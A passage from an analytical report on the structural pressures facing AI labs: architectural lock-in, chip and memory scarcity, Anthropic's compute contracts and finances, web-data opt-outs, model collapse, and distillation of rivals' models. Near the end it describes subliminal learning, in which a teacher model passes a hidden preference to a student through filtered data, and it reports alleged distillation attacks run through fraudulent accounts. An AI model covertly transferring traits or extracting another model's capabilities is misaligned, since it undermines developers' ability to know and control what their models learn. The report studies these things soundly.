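Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that the labs should share the cost. But they also say that if arranging such a deal costs too much, the better outcome was never feasible, so nobody made an avoidable mistake. That may be a reasonable way to decide whether a market failed, but it doesn't help Larch's leaders, who face the same $2 billion bill whether or not anyone was to blame. Path dependence of any degree can leave a lab stuck with a design if leaving costs enough.

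### What evidence of lock-in must show

Anyone who claims that an industry is locked into a design has to show three things. First, a viable alternative must exist; otherwise the design has persisted only because nothing else works. Second, switching must cost more than any one party will pay; otherwise people may be keeping the design because they like it. Third, early events must have caused the outcome, so that a different beginning would have led to a different result. The Betamax case does not meet the third condition, because Betamax had an early lead and still lost to VHS.

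The hardest part to establish is that a viable alternative exists. As the reactor case shows, a neglected design may perform badly because it is inferior or because few people have worked on it. The best evidence would be a trial in which both designs received similar effort, or a rival design that performed as well with much less effort.

To show third-degree path dependence, one would also have to name someone who knew about the better option and had a practical way to achieve it.

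### The hardware lottery

In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case that early accidents shape AI research. She argued that success in research is partly a "hardware lottery", in which an idea can beat a better one because it happens to suit the chips and software of the day. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) applies her argument to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Researchers had worked out many of its key concepts by the 1980s, but they could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s, partly because they lacked suitable chips. GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games, turned out to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. Once deep learning began to work, investors paid for more data and more computers, which made it work better still.

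The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, fits this account too. Most earlier language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. In training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, which keeps a GPU's many small processors busy. Its designers chose it partly for that reason, and they might have chosen a different architecture if they had been using other chips.

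So there is good evidence for an early cause, the demand for better graphics, which came from well outside AI. Hooker's history doesn't establish that another method would have done better than deep learning if it had had the right chips. It also includes a well-known case of a method escaping lock-in. Neural networks were out of favor for decades, while most AI researchers worked on systems of logical rules, but they eventually became the dominant method. Klinger and colleagues quote the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who was encouraged by this in 2017 and hoped his own neglected methods might have their turn in "another couple decades". This precedent doesn't help a lab, which would run out of money long before then.

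The transformer's rise is evidence that the industry can change designs. In 2017, recurrent networks had the established software, the experienced researchers and the commercial products, yet within a few years labs had abandoned them for most language work. But the transformer had the great advantage of running better than recurrent networks on the chips that labs already owned. A design that needed new chips would have been much harder to adopt.

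### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when everyone would benefit if some of them kept working on an alternative. A researcher who does so bears the whole burden and gets only a small part of the benefit. If researchers are crowding into one approach, the range of subjects they write about should shrink.

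To look for narrowing, Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. They kept those in four AI and machine-learning categories, plus papers from other fields that used the same technical terms unusually often. A program then grouped words that tend to occur together into 750 topics, such as medical scans or online advertising. The researchers dropped 193 topics that were too general or hard to interpret.

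They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly researchers spread their work over the topics. Weitzman diversity is how far apart the topics are, regardless of how many papers each has. Two topics are farther apart if they seldom occur in the same paper. Rao-Stirling diversity combines both ideas by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results. Suppose there are only two topics, at a distance of 1. If each has half the papers, Rao-Stirling diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25. If the split is 90 to 10, it falls to 0.09, while Weitzman diversity stays the same.

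Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly rose and levelled off earlier. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of choosing papers and topics, they again found a rise followed by a plateau, and in some versions a decline. A plateau means that the field stopped becoming more varied, not that it narrowed, and this one followed several years of large increases in diversity.

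In random samples of 1,000 papers written after 2015, those with company authors were less diverse on every measure than those from other institutions. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendation systems and making GPUs run faster, and less about health, law and ethics, or methods other than deep learning.

The difference in research breadth between companies and other organisations is less certain after adjusting for how much each one publishes. Klinger and colleagues made this adjustment in 18 versions of their calculation, covering 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020. The estimated effect of being a company was at least twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance, in only five versions. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, so if AI research is narrow, commercial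 pressure can't be the only reason.

None of this is direct evidence of lock-in. The topics are mostly subjects and applications, so a field could study hundreds of them using one kind of network. The researchers also did not test whether a neglected method would have worked better or estimate what switching would cost. They say their study covers the early steps towards lock-in, when a design gains momentum and people explore fewer alternatives, but not the later stage, when people regret the choice. Specialising in a method also does not necessarily lock labs into it. Recurrent networks were among the topics in which companies specialised, yet labs were already leaving them for the transformer.

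### Chips, software and coding agents

Since 2020, labs have spent far more on chips and software for transformers, so switching to another architecture may have become harder. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) explains how this can happen in any science. It compares science to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Each step goes downhill from the current position, so the procedure can end in a shallow valley when a deeper one lies beyond the ridge. In science, students spend years learning the existing methods and later review papers by the standards of those methods. Funders want preliminary results, which are easiest to get with an established approach.

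AI benchmarks could have a similar effect. A new design has to compete with transformers that thousands of engineers have tuned for years, and a lab is unlikely to pay for a large training run until the design has done well in small ones. A method whose advantages appear only at large scale might therefore never be tested at that scale. This is plausible, but Mabrok's argument is incomplete. He maintains that fundamentally better frameworks exist but offers no way to measure how good an unbuilt one would be.

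Switching costs are easier to observe, and the biggest labs have been able to bear them. People have often described the amount of AI software written for Nvidia's chips as the industry's strongest lock-in, yet Anthropic runs its work on four companies' chips, and Google trains Gemini on its own. The analyst Patrick Moorhead has said that only the biggest AI companies can afford such moves, which suggests that a smaller developer may be locked in to one supplier even when a frontier lab isn't.

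The variety of AI chips is strong evidence against lock-in to Nvidia but weak evidence against lock-in to the transformer. GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips are all very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does, so a lab can move from one to another and keep its transformer. A lab that wanted a design with a quite different kind of arithmetic might find that all these chips suited it badly.

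Some developers have changed the design itself, one part at a time. A standard transformer compares every word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi Linear (October 2025) make these comparisons in only a quarter of their layers. The other layers use a method that takes less computation. People in Arthur's model must choose A or B outright, whereas an engineer can replace three-quarters of the layers and test the result. These hybrids still run on ordinary GPUs, so they show that developers can modify the transformer, but not that they could switch to different hardware.

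AI systems that write software could lower the cost of larger changes. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes coding agents that plan, write, test and correct a program from a written specification. Such agents are well suited to moving a program to another chip, because the old version serves as the specification and engineers can check the new version's results against it. David's typists, by contrast, were expensive to retrain, so the machines had to fit them. If agents make AI software cheap to convert, one of David's three causes of lock-in largely disappears.

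Agents could also entrench what already exists. They learn from existing code, most of it written for popular libraries and standard designs, so they probably write better programs for a transformer than for an unfamiliar architecture. Schieferdecker expects new forms of path dependence as well, since whoever controls the AI systems that write software controls how others produce it. She writes mainly about Germany and Europe, but a company that can change chips easily because it relies on another company's agent has exchanged one dependence for another. Mabrok discusses AI both as a way to explore neglected ideas and as something that could deepen lock-in. Neither measures which effect is stronger.

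### Which degree the evidence reaches

AI methods almost certainly show first-degree path dependence. Chips developed for games helped deep learning succeed, and the transformer succeeded partly because it suited those chips. The software and skills built up since then make it cheaper to continue with transformers than to start again. This is enough to support the weak claim, that departing from established methods is costly.

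Second-degree path dependence is possible, but nobody has shown it. Showing it would require a design that outperforms the transformer, or clearly would have with similar investment, and the candidates so far are mostly modified transformers. There is even less evidence for third-degree path dependence. Larch's researchers know their design is better only because that is assumed in the example. A real lab would have to spend a good part of the $2 billion to find out.

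The evidence from AI methods also gives little support to the middle claim, that no lab can depart from standard methods alone and remain viable. Individual labs have adopted new chips and altered the transformer, and carried on. But they made these changes to get cheaper or better models. A lab that chose a design because it was easier to control might have to accept a weaker model for years, with no savings to offset it. Nobody has yet tried this at the frontier, so it is unknown how much performance a lab would lose. Labs have the best evidence, because they know which designs their researchers tried and dropped, but they seldom publish it.

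## Compute: scarce supply and long contracts

A lab that kept its present methods but wanted to train less, or later, would have to deal mainly with its compute suppliers. Scarce chips limit every lab, and long contracts for them put a lab under pressure to keep earning.

### Why AI chips are scarce

To make an AI chip, one factory prints the processor on a silicon disc called a wafer, other factories make stacks of very fast memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. A shortage at any of these steps delays the finished chip.

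TSMC makes most of the processors. Its head, C. C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that almost all AI chips come from its factories, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *AI晶片需求強勁 魏哲家：上修今年全年營收增幅至44%* (2026). He added that AI will need the most advanced manufacturing whichever technical path it takes. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but chip designers' choices so far support him. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all moved to TSMC's N3 process in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). Even a lab big enough to switch between these chip families therefore still depends on TSMC's N3 capacity.

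TSMC was slow to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by The Decoder, expected orders to exceed the capacity of TSMC's N3 lines in the second half of 2026. It thought TSMC would need at least two more years to catch up because new factories take so long to build and equip. TSMC has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for investment in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

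AI chips are displacing other products. They take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects 86% in 2027. Much of the added capacity comes from smartphones, which are selling badly because memory has become expensive. Moving a quarter of the phone wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs. So AI companies can still get more chips while the factories are full, but only to the extent that other buyers give up capacity.

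The main packaging method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places processors and memory side by side on a densely wired base so that data can pass between them quickly. The research arm of the trade paper DIGITIMES expects suppliers to ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027 and TSMC to package 85.8% of them (UDN, *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*). In July 2026, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September, when Nvidia and Apple held most of TSMC's advanced production and packaging capacity (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

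Nvidia remains TSMC's largest packaging customer, but its share is probably shrinking. Morgan Stanley expects it to fall in 2027 as AMD's rises, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google produce its TPUs, to need about 18% of the wafers that TSMC packages that year.

Packaging may also be the first of the three shortages to ease. DIGITIMES expects demand of about 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, and TSMC is rumoured to reach at least 200,000 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). But the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC had not finished ordering it in July. Some chip designers are also turning to other suppliers. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some Trainium3 chips in 2027, and Google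 plans to use it for a new TPU in 2028.

The memory supply looks worse. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that a processor can read a lot of data at once. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and the newest version may use nearly four times as much. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM at scale. All three already favour it over ordinary memory, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, so they have less and less ordinary production left to convert.

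SK hynix supplies almost half the market and says customers want twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). In October 2026 it told investors that its memory was "effectively sold out" through 2029, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports. That claim includes orders still under discussion. Signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover just over half of production in 2027 and 2028.

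SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 80% of revenue for the third quarter, which a manufacturer could hardly earn if its customers could buy elsewhere. The company's forecast that the memory shortage will last through 2030 deserves more suspicion than its accounts, because a memory maker gains from persuading buyers to hurry. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* is more cautious and cites industry forecasts of a shortage through at least 2027.

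### A shortage that money could not fix

Meta trains its own models and has a large advertising income, but it also buys access to Google's Gemini. It had been using Gemini for coding and chatbots, according to Dent's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots* (2026). The Financial Times reported in June that Google had told Meta in March 2026 that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy. Some of Meta's internal AI projects fell behind, and the company asked staff to use AI more sparingly, according to *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI models* (The Indian Express, 2026).

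The evidence suggests that Google limited Meta's compute because of a real shortage rather than to weaken a competitor. Google also limited other customers, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that a lack of compute had held back sales in its cloud business. Someone at Google still had to decide which customers would get less compute than they wanted.

A shortage makes a lab's leaders reluctant to give up capacity, though it does not oblige them to keep building. Because memory is booked years ahead, a lab that gave up its reservations for a year might need several more years to get them back. Buyers know this, and some are already asking memory makers for contracts longer than the usual five years. Scarcity is therefore one reason labs sign the long contracts that later make it expensive to slow down.

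### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus contains the best public record of long-term compute contracts. Several are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less. Anthropic told investors about its agreement with Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

The first public version, of 26 October 2026, left the total blank. An amendment on 2 November put it at $895.4 billion through 2045, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Another amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due in the first year to $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei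 Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Anthropic may never pay about $213.8 billion of this money, because it falls under agreements that a party can terminate or that depend on some condition, such as a supplier finding finance or a site. The other $681.6 billion, or 76% of the total, is neither terminable nor conditional. In the first year, only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion is terminable or conditional, so Anthropic is firmly committed to about 94% of it, provided that its suppliers deliver.

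Reuters had earlier reported a total of $518 billion across six partners, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, 2026). About 80% of that is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, and it is split among Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion). The rest is up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, most of which Anthropic can cancel, and about $20 billion for AMD.

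When the public version appeared a month later, Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in it and got $782 billion to $807 billion. The upper figure is $289 billion above Reuters' total. Larger deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for $53 billion of the difference, and deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, account for $86 billion. The remaining $150 billion is a high estimate for TPU capacity whose price depends on what suppliers deliver. Anthropic now estimates payments of that kind at $150 billion to $175 billion and leaves them out of its own total.

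| Total | Published by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, 29 September | Six partners, including the most that Anthropic might pay SpaceX |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, after 26 October | All deals named in the first public filing, including TPU capacity with no fixed price |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases through 2045, excluding deals with no fixed price |
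| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | Updated total for purchase commitments and leases |

### One year's revenue and one year's bill

Totals that run to 2045 are a poor guide to what a lab can afford next year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $69.8 billion the company owes its compute suppliers in the following year. If sales stopped growing, its revenue would not cover those payments, let alone salaries.

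Anthropic's compute contracts in effect require it to grow. Compute cost the company 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to Observer. That is a rate of about $39 billion a year, and the payments due in the next year are almost 1.8 times that. So far sales are growing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that they were running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October, up from $71 billion a month earlier.

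Leaders considering restraint need to know what would happen if that growth ended, and the published figures allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $0.57 billion implies that it spent $7.7 billion on everything other than compute, or about $31 billion a year. The table keeps revenue and those other costs at their third-quarter level and spreads the later commitments evenly.

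| Billions of dollars | Year to September 2027 | Each year from then to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68 | 68 |
| Commitments due | 70 | 116 |
| Other costs | 31 | 31 |
| Shortfall | 33 | 79 |

Anthropic has a lot of money to cover a shortfall. At the end of June it held about $132 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to passages of the prospectus that thezvi quotes. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion by the end of September, including unused bank credit.

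The share sale in November and a private sale to business partners also raised a total of more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nearly $2 billion of that went to the founders for their own shares, which leaves about $105 billion for the company before fees.

That makes roughly $252 billion. With no growth, Anthropic could pay its bills until about the middle of 2030. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would last until about the spring of 2029. A short pause that cut revenue by a third for six months would cost $11 billion, less than 5% of the total.

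These dates are probably too generous, because the calculation leaves out interest and the contracts with no fixed price, and assumes that banks would keep lending to a company whose sales had halved. But even if the cushion were half as large, the contracts alone would not stop Anthropic from holding back a model for six months. For a short delay by this one lab, the bills support the weak claim but not the middle one. A lab that permanently gave up growth would be in serious trouble before the end of the decade.

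### Ways out of a contract

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX for Nvidia chips is easier to leave than some others. From December 2026, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, though the $69.8 billion may not include all of this spending. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. This eases the pressure on Anthropic by letting it cut its spending quickly, but SpaceX could also withdraw the chips and leave Anthropic short of compute.

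Most of the other large agreements have no comparable exit. Anthropic can leave Google, Amazon or AMD only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Nscale charges only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either party can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda does not secure its building in time, but Anthropic cannot use this exit just because it changes its mind.

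A lab with too much capacity could also try to rent it out, as SpaceX does, if its contracts allow that. The shortage would make customers easy to find. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA points out that Google's TPUs might be harder to rent out than Nvidia's GPUs, since fewer customers can use them. For a lab that wants to slow AI development generally, a more awkward problem is that the most likely customers are other labs, which would use the chips to train their own models.

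### Borrowed money

Lenders have a growing stake in these payments. In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Anthropic owes rent to the new company, which owes the debt.

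Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. It would pay any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's largest possible payment is about $43 billion. Moody's, the ratings agency, considers Broadcom financially strong but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk.

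Another agreement with Broadcom most clearly shows how financing can pressure a lab to keep selling. To conserve cash, Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can convert into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and the holder can convert the notes at 85% of the market price, which would further dilute existing shareholders.

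Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, observes that suppliers' guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. The Bank of England warned about AI borrowing in November 2026. If lenders became nervous about the whole industry, a lab might find credit more expensive just as its customers were cutting back. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also borrow to buy chips, and the company has told investors that in those conditions they might deliver less, or nothing. Anthropic would then no longer be under pressure from the contract to earn revenue, but the shortage of compute would limit what it could build.

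OpenAI's position is harder to calculate because it has not published a prospectus. Reuters compared Anthropic's $518 billion with Stargate, a $500 billion plan whose cost OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. OpenAI's share should therefore be less than $500 billion, though it may have other commitments. In October its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, and it projected $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI would last in the same test without knowing its cash and payment dates. Anthropic's ability to afford a delay does not show that its rivals could afford one too.

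### What the contracts require

Anthropic's suppliers want to be paid, and none of the contract terms that Tom's Hardware lists requires Anthropic to train any model. In principle, its leaders could stop training and use every chip to run existing models for customers.

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move compute between uses. It decides for itself how to divide the compute, though it does not disclose how. The share going to training, research and internal use rose from about half in the first half of 2025 to about two thirds a year later. Anthropic had far more compute by then and put most of the increase into research.

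In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers, who paid it $16.3 billion, and at least $5.9 billion on research and internal use. Shifting a third of the research and internal spending to serving customers would raise serving capacity by more than 80%, and Anthropic has said it lacked the capacity to meet demand. Revenue would probably rise by much less, because unmet demand may not have been that large. Even so, a lab in this position can make it easier to pay its bills by cutting research, at least for a while.

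How long that would work depends on whether customers stay with a model that no longer improves. Research also makes existing services cheaper. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said the cost per task was about 40% lower than with Opus 5. A lab that stopped all research would give up such savings as well as more capable models.

Take-or-pay contracts do make training more tempting when sales fall. While customers are queuing, a lab that trains a model gives up sales it could have made with the same chips. If sales fall and chips stand idle, the lab has already paid for them, and another run costs almost nothing extra. Winner expected people in this situation to look for a use for whatever they already had. A lab that slowed its releases and lost customers would then have more spare compute for training than before, and its leaders would have to decide to leave it unused.

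## Data: shared sources, model-written text and rivals' outputs

A lab with enough chips still needs training data. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web since 2008 and gives the results away. OpenAI took more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, its 2020 model, from this archive, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025). Labs also run their own crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy the pages. Either way, labs depend on what millions of other people write and are willing to share.

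Some publishers sell access to their articles. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but tell its rivals' crawlers to stay away, which *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) attributes to licensing deals. A rival that wants the same articles has to negotiate its own deal.

Labs need human ratings and practice tasks for post-training, and the companies that supply them may also serve competitors. Labs can make many of the practice tasks themselves. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large system that Moonshot built to generate tasks for its 2025 model, which then practised in both real and simulated environments. Human judgement is harder to replace with software when a lab wants to know what people prefer.

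### How much of the web has closed

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it, but European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text restricted from AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to more than 5% in several training collections, and to more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites. Websites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used selection from Common Crawl, and often contradicted robots.txt.

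The newest large count looks much lower, but it gives a tiny shop's website as much weight as a national newspaper's. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports on 3.4 million websites in five Central European countries, checked in October 2026. The share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31% opted out.

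Other measurements also suggest that the sites labs most want are the most likely to refuse AI crawlers. Lawenda cites *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. According to counts in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), about 47% of the examples from the 50 largest sources in a large collection of captioned images came from sites that bar OpenAI's crawler completely.

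Often a third party, rather than the lab or the site's owner, decides whether a site refuses AI training. In August or early September 2026, Shoptet, a platform for online shops, began adding a line to its customers' files that refuses AI training unless the shopkeeper changes the setting. Lawenda calculates that the Czech figure would have been 0.8% without this default. Where owners had to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% did.

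Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler are mostly missing from every collection built on its archive. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of those that Common Crawl had recorded. An established lab can keep using text it copied before a site blocked crawlers, so the block mainly limits its supply of recent material. A newcomer can't easily get the older text.

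### A web that models help to write

AI models have written a growing share of the text that crawlers can still reach. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl. They also tested pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed, to estimate how often the software wrongly flags human writing.

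The share of AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It is highest on English pages, at 33%, and on the small, little-linked sites that make up most of the web. It is 12% on the few hundred most central sites and about 6% on American government and university domains. A lab can therefore take in less AI text by favouring well-connected sites, but it would then lose much of what only small sites cover.

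The share is higher among new pages than on the web as a whole, since old pages predate chatbots. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of English pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For English pages of any age, they put the figure at 10% in July 2026, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate a month later. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, but they probably used different cutoffs between human and AI-edited pages, and only Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors. The current share is much less certain than the upward trend.

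People publish text that models write, crawlers collect it, and labs train later models on it. No lab can stop this feedback loop by changing its own model, because its crawlers also collect text written by other labs' models.

### Why copying copies loses variety

Suppose a bag contains 100 cards, each with the name of a different bird. Someone draws a card, copies the name onto a new card and puts the original back, then repeats this until there are 100 new cards. The new cards go into a second bag, which is copied in the same way, and so on. The chance that a given bird is missing from the second bag is 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%. On average, 63 birds remain after one round, 47 after two and about 16 after ten. A bird that drops out can't return, so eventually every card has the same name.

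A model trained on another model's text also learns from a limited sample, and rare words and facts disappear first. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), using a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on a collection of text, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next generation on those continuations. When they gave the fifth-generation model a passage about medieval church towers, its continuation mentioned something translated into more than 100 languages.

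Later generations produced more of the text that was most probable under the original model, along with odd errors that the original model would never have made. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, performance fell only slightly.

That last result suggests keeping the original data. If the original 100 bird cards stay in the bag and each round adds 100 copies, no bird can vanish, although the originals make up only 9% of the cards after ten rounds. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that AI models' errors likewise stay bounded if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them.

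Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that accumulation is much closer to what labs do, since nobody deletes existing web data after training a model. They also found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising.

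Experiments since then have shown that model-written text can help. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third model-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style material generated by another model did clearly worse. The study tested a single round of training on model-written text, using models far smaller than frontier models, so it provides little evidence about degradation that builds up over generations.

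Researchers now broadly agree that training only on model-written text makes models worse, and that keeping plenty of real text prevents the most severe decline. They still disagree about the long run. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work suggesting that accumulating synthetic text alongside real text only delays collapse, and that each generation may need fresh human text. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data, though it concludes that careful accumulation can avoid a catastrophe. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare material to disappear, but don't know how much.

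For a lab, then, the loop is mostly an expense, because the lab has to keep old archives, look for new human writing and check what it collects. Nothing in these results would force it to train sooner or build larger models.

### Learning from a rival's model

Labs also deliberately train models on other models' outputs, which is called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to imitate its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It accuses three Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

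OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026. On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China has rejected such claims.

The accusers are not neutral. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that Anthropic used its complaint to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people also accuse the American labs of using others' data without permission. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from them. EconoTimes notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a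 whole.

Even so, a lab that sells access to a capable model can only partly control who trains on its outputs. It can close suspicious accounts, but developers have also bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Copying also happens in the other direction. The same article cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with models including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

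Distillation makes it easier for rivals to catch up with a leading lab that slows its research but keeps selling its best model. If the lab withholds the model instead, it loses sales but leaves its rivals with a weaker model to distill.

### Traits that pass between models unseen

A model can pass on traits that developers did not mean to copy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came to favour the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

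The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different starting models. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that training the teacher to favor owls, for example, shifts its weights slightly. If the student starts with the same weights, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to shift the student's weights in a similar direction. This wouldn't be expected if the student started with different weights.

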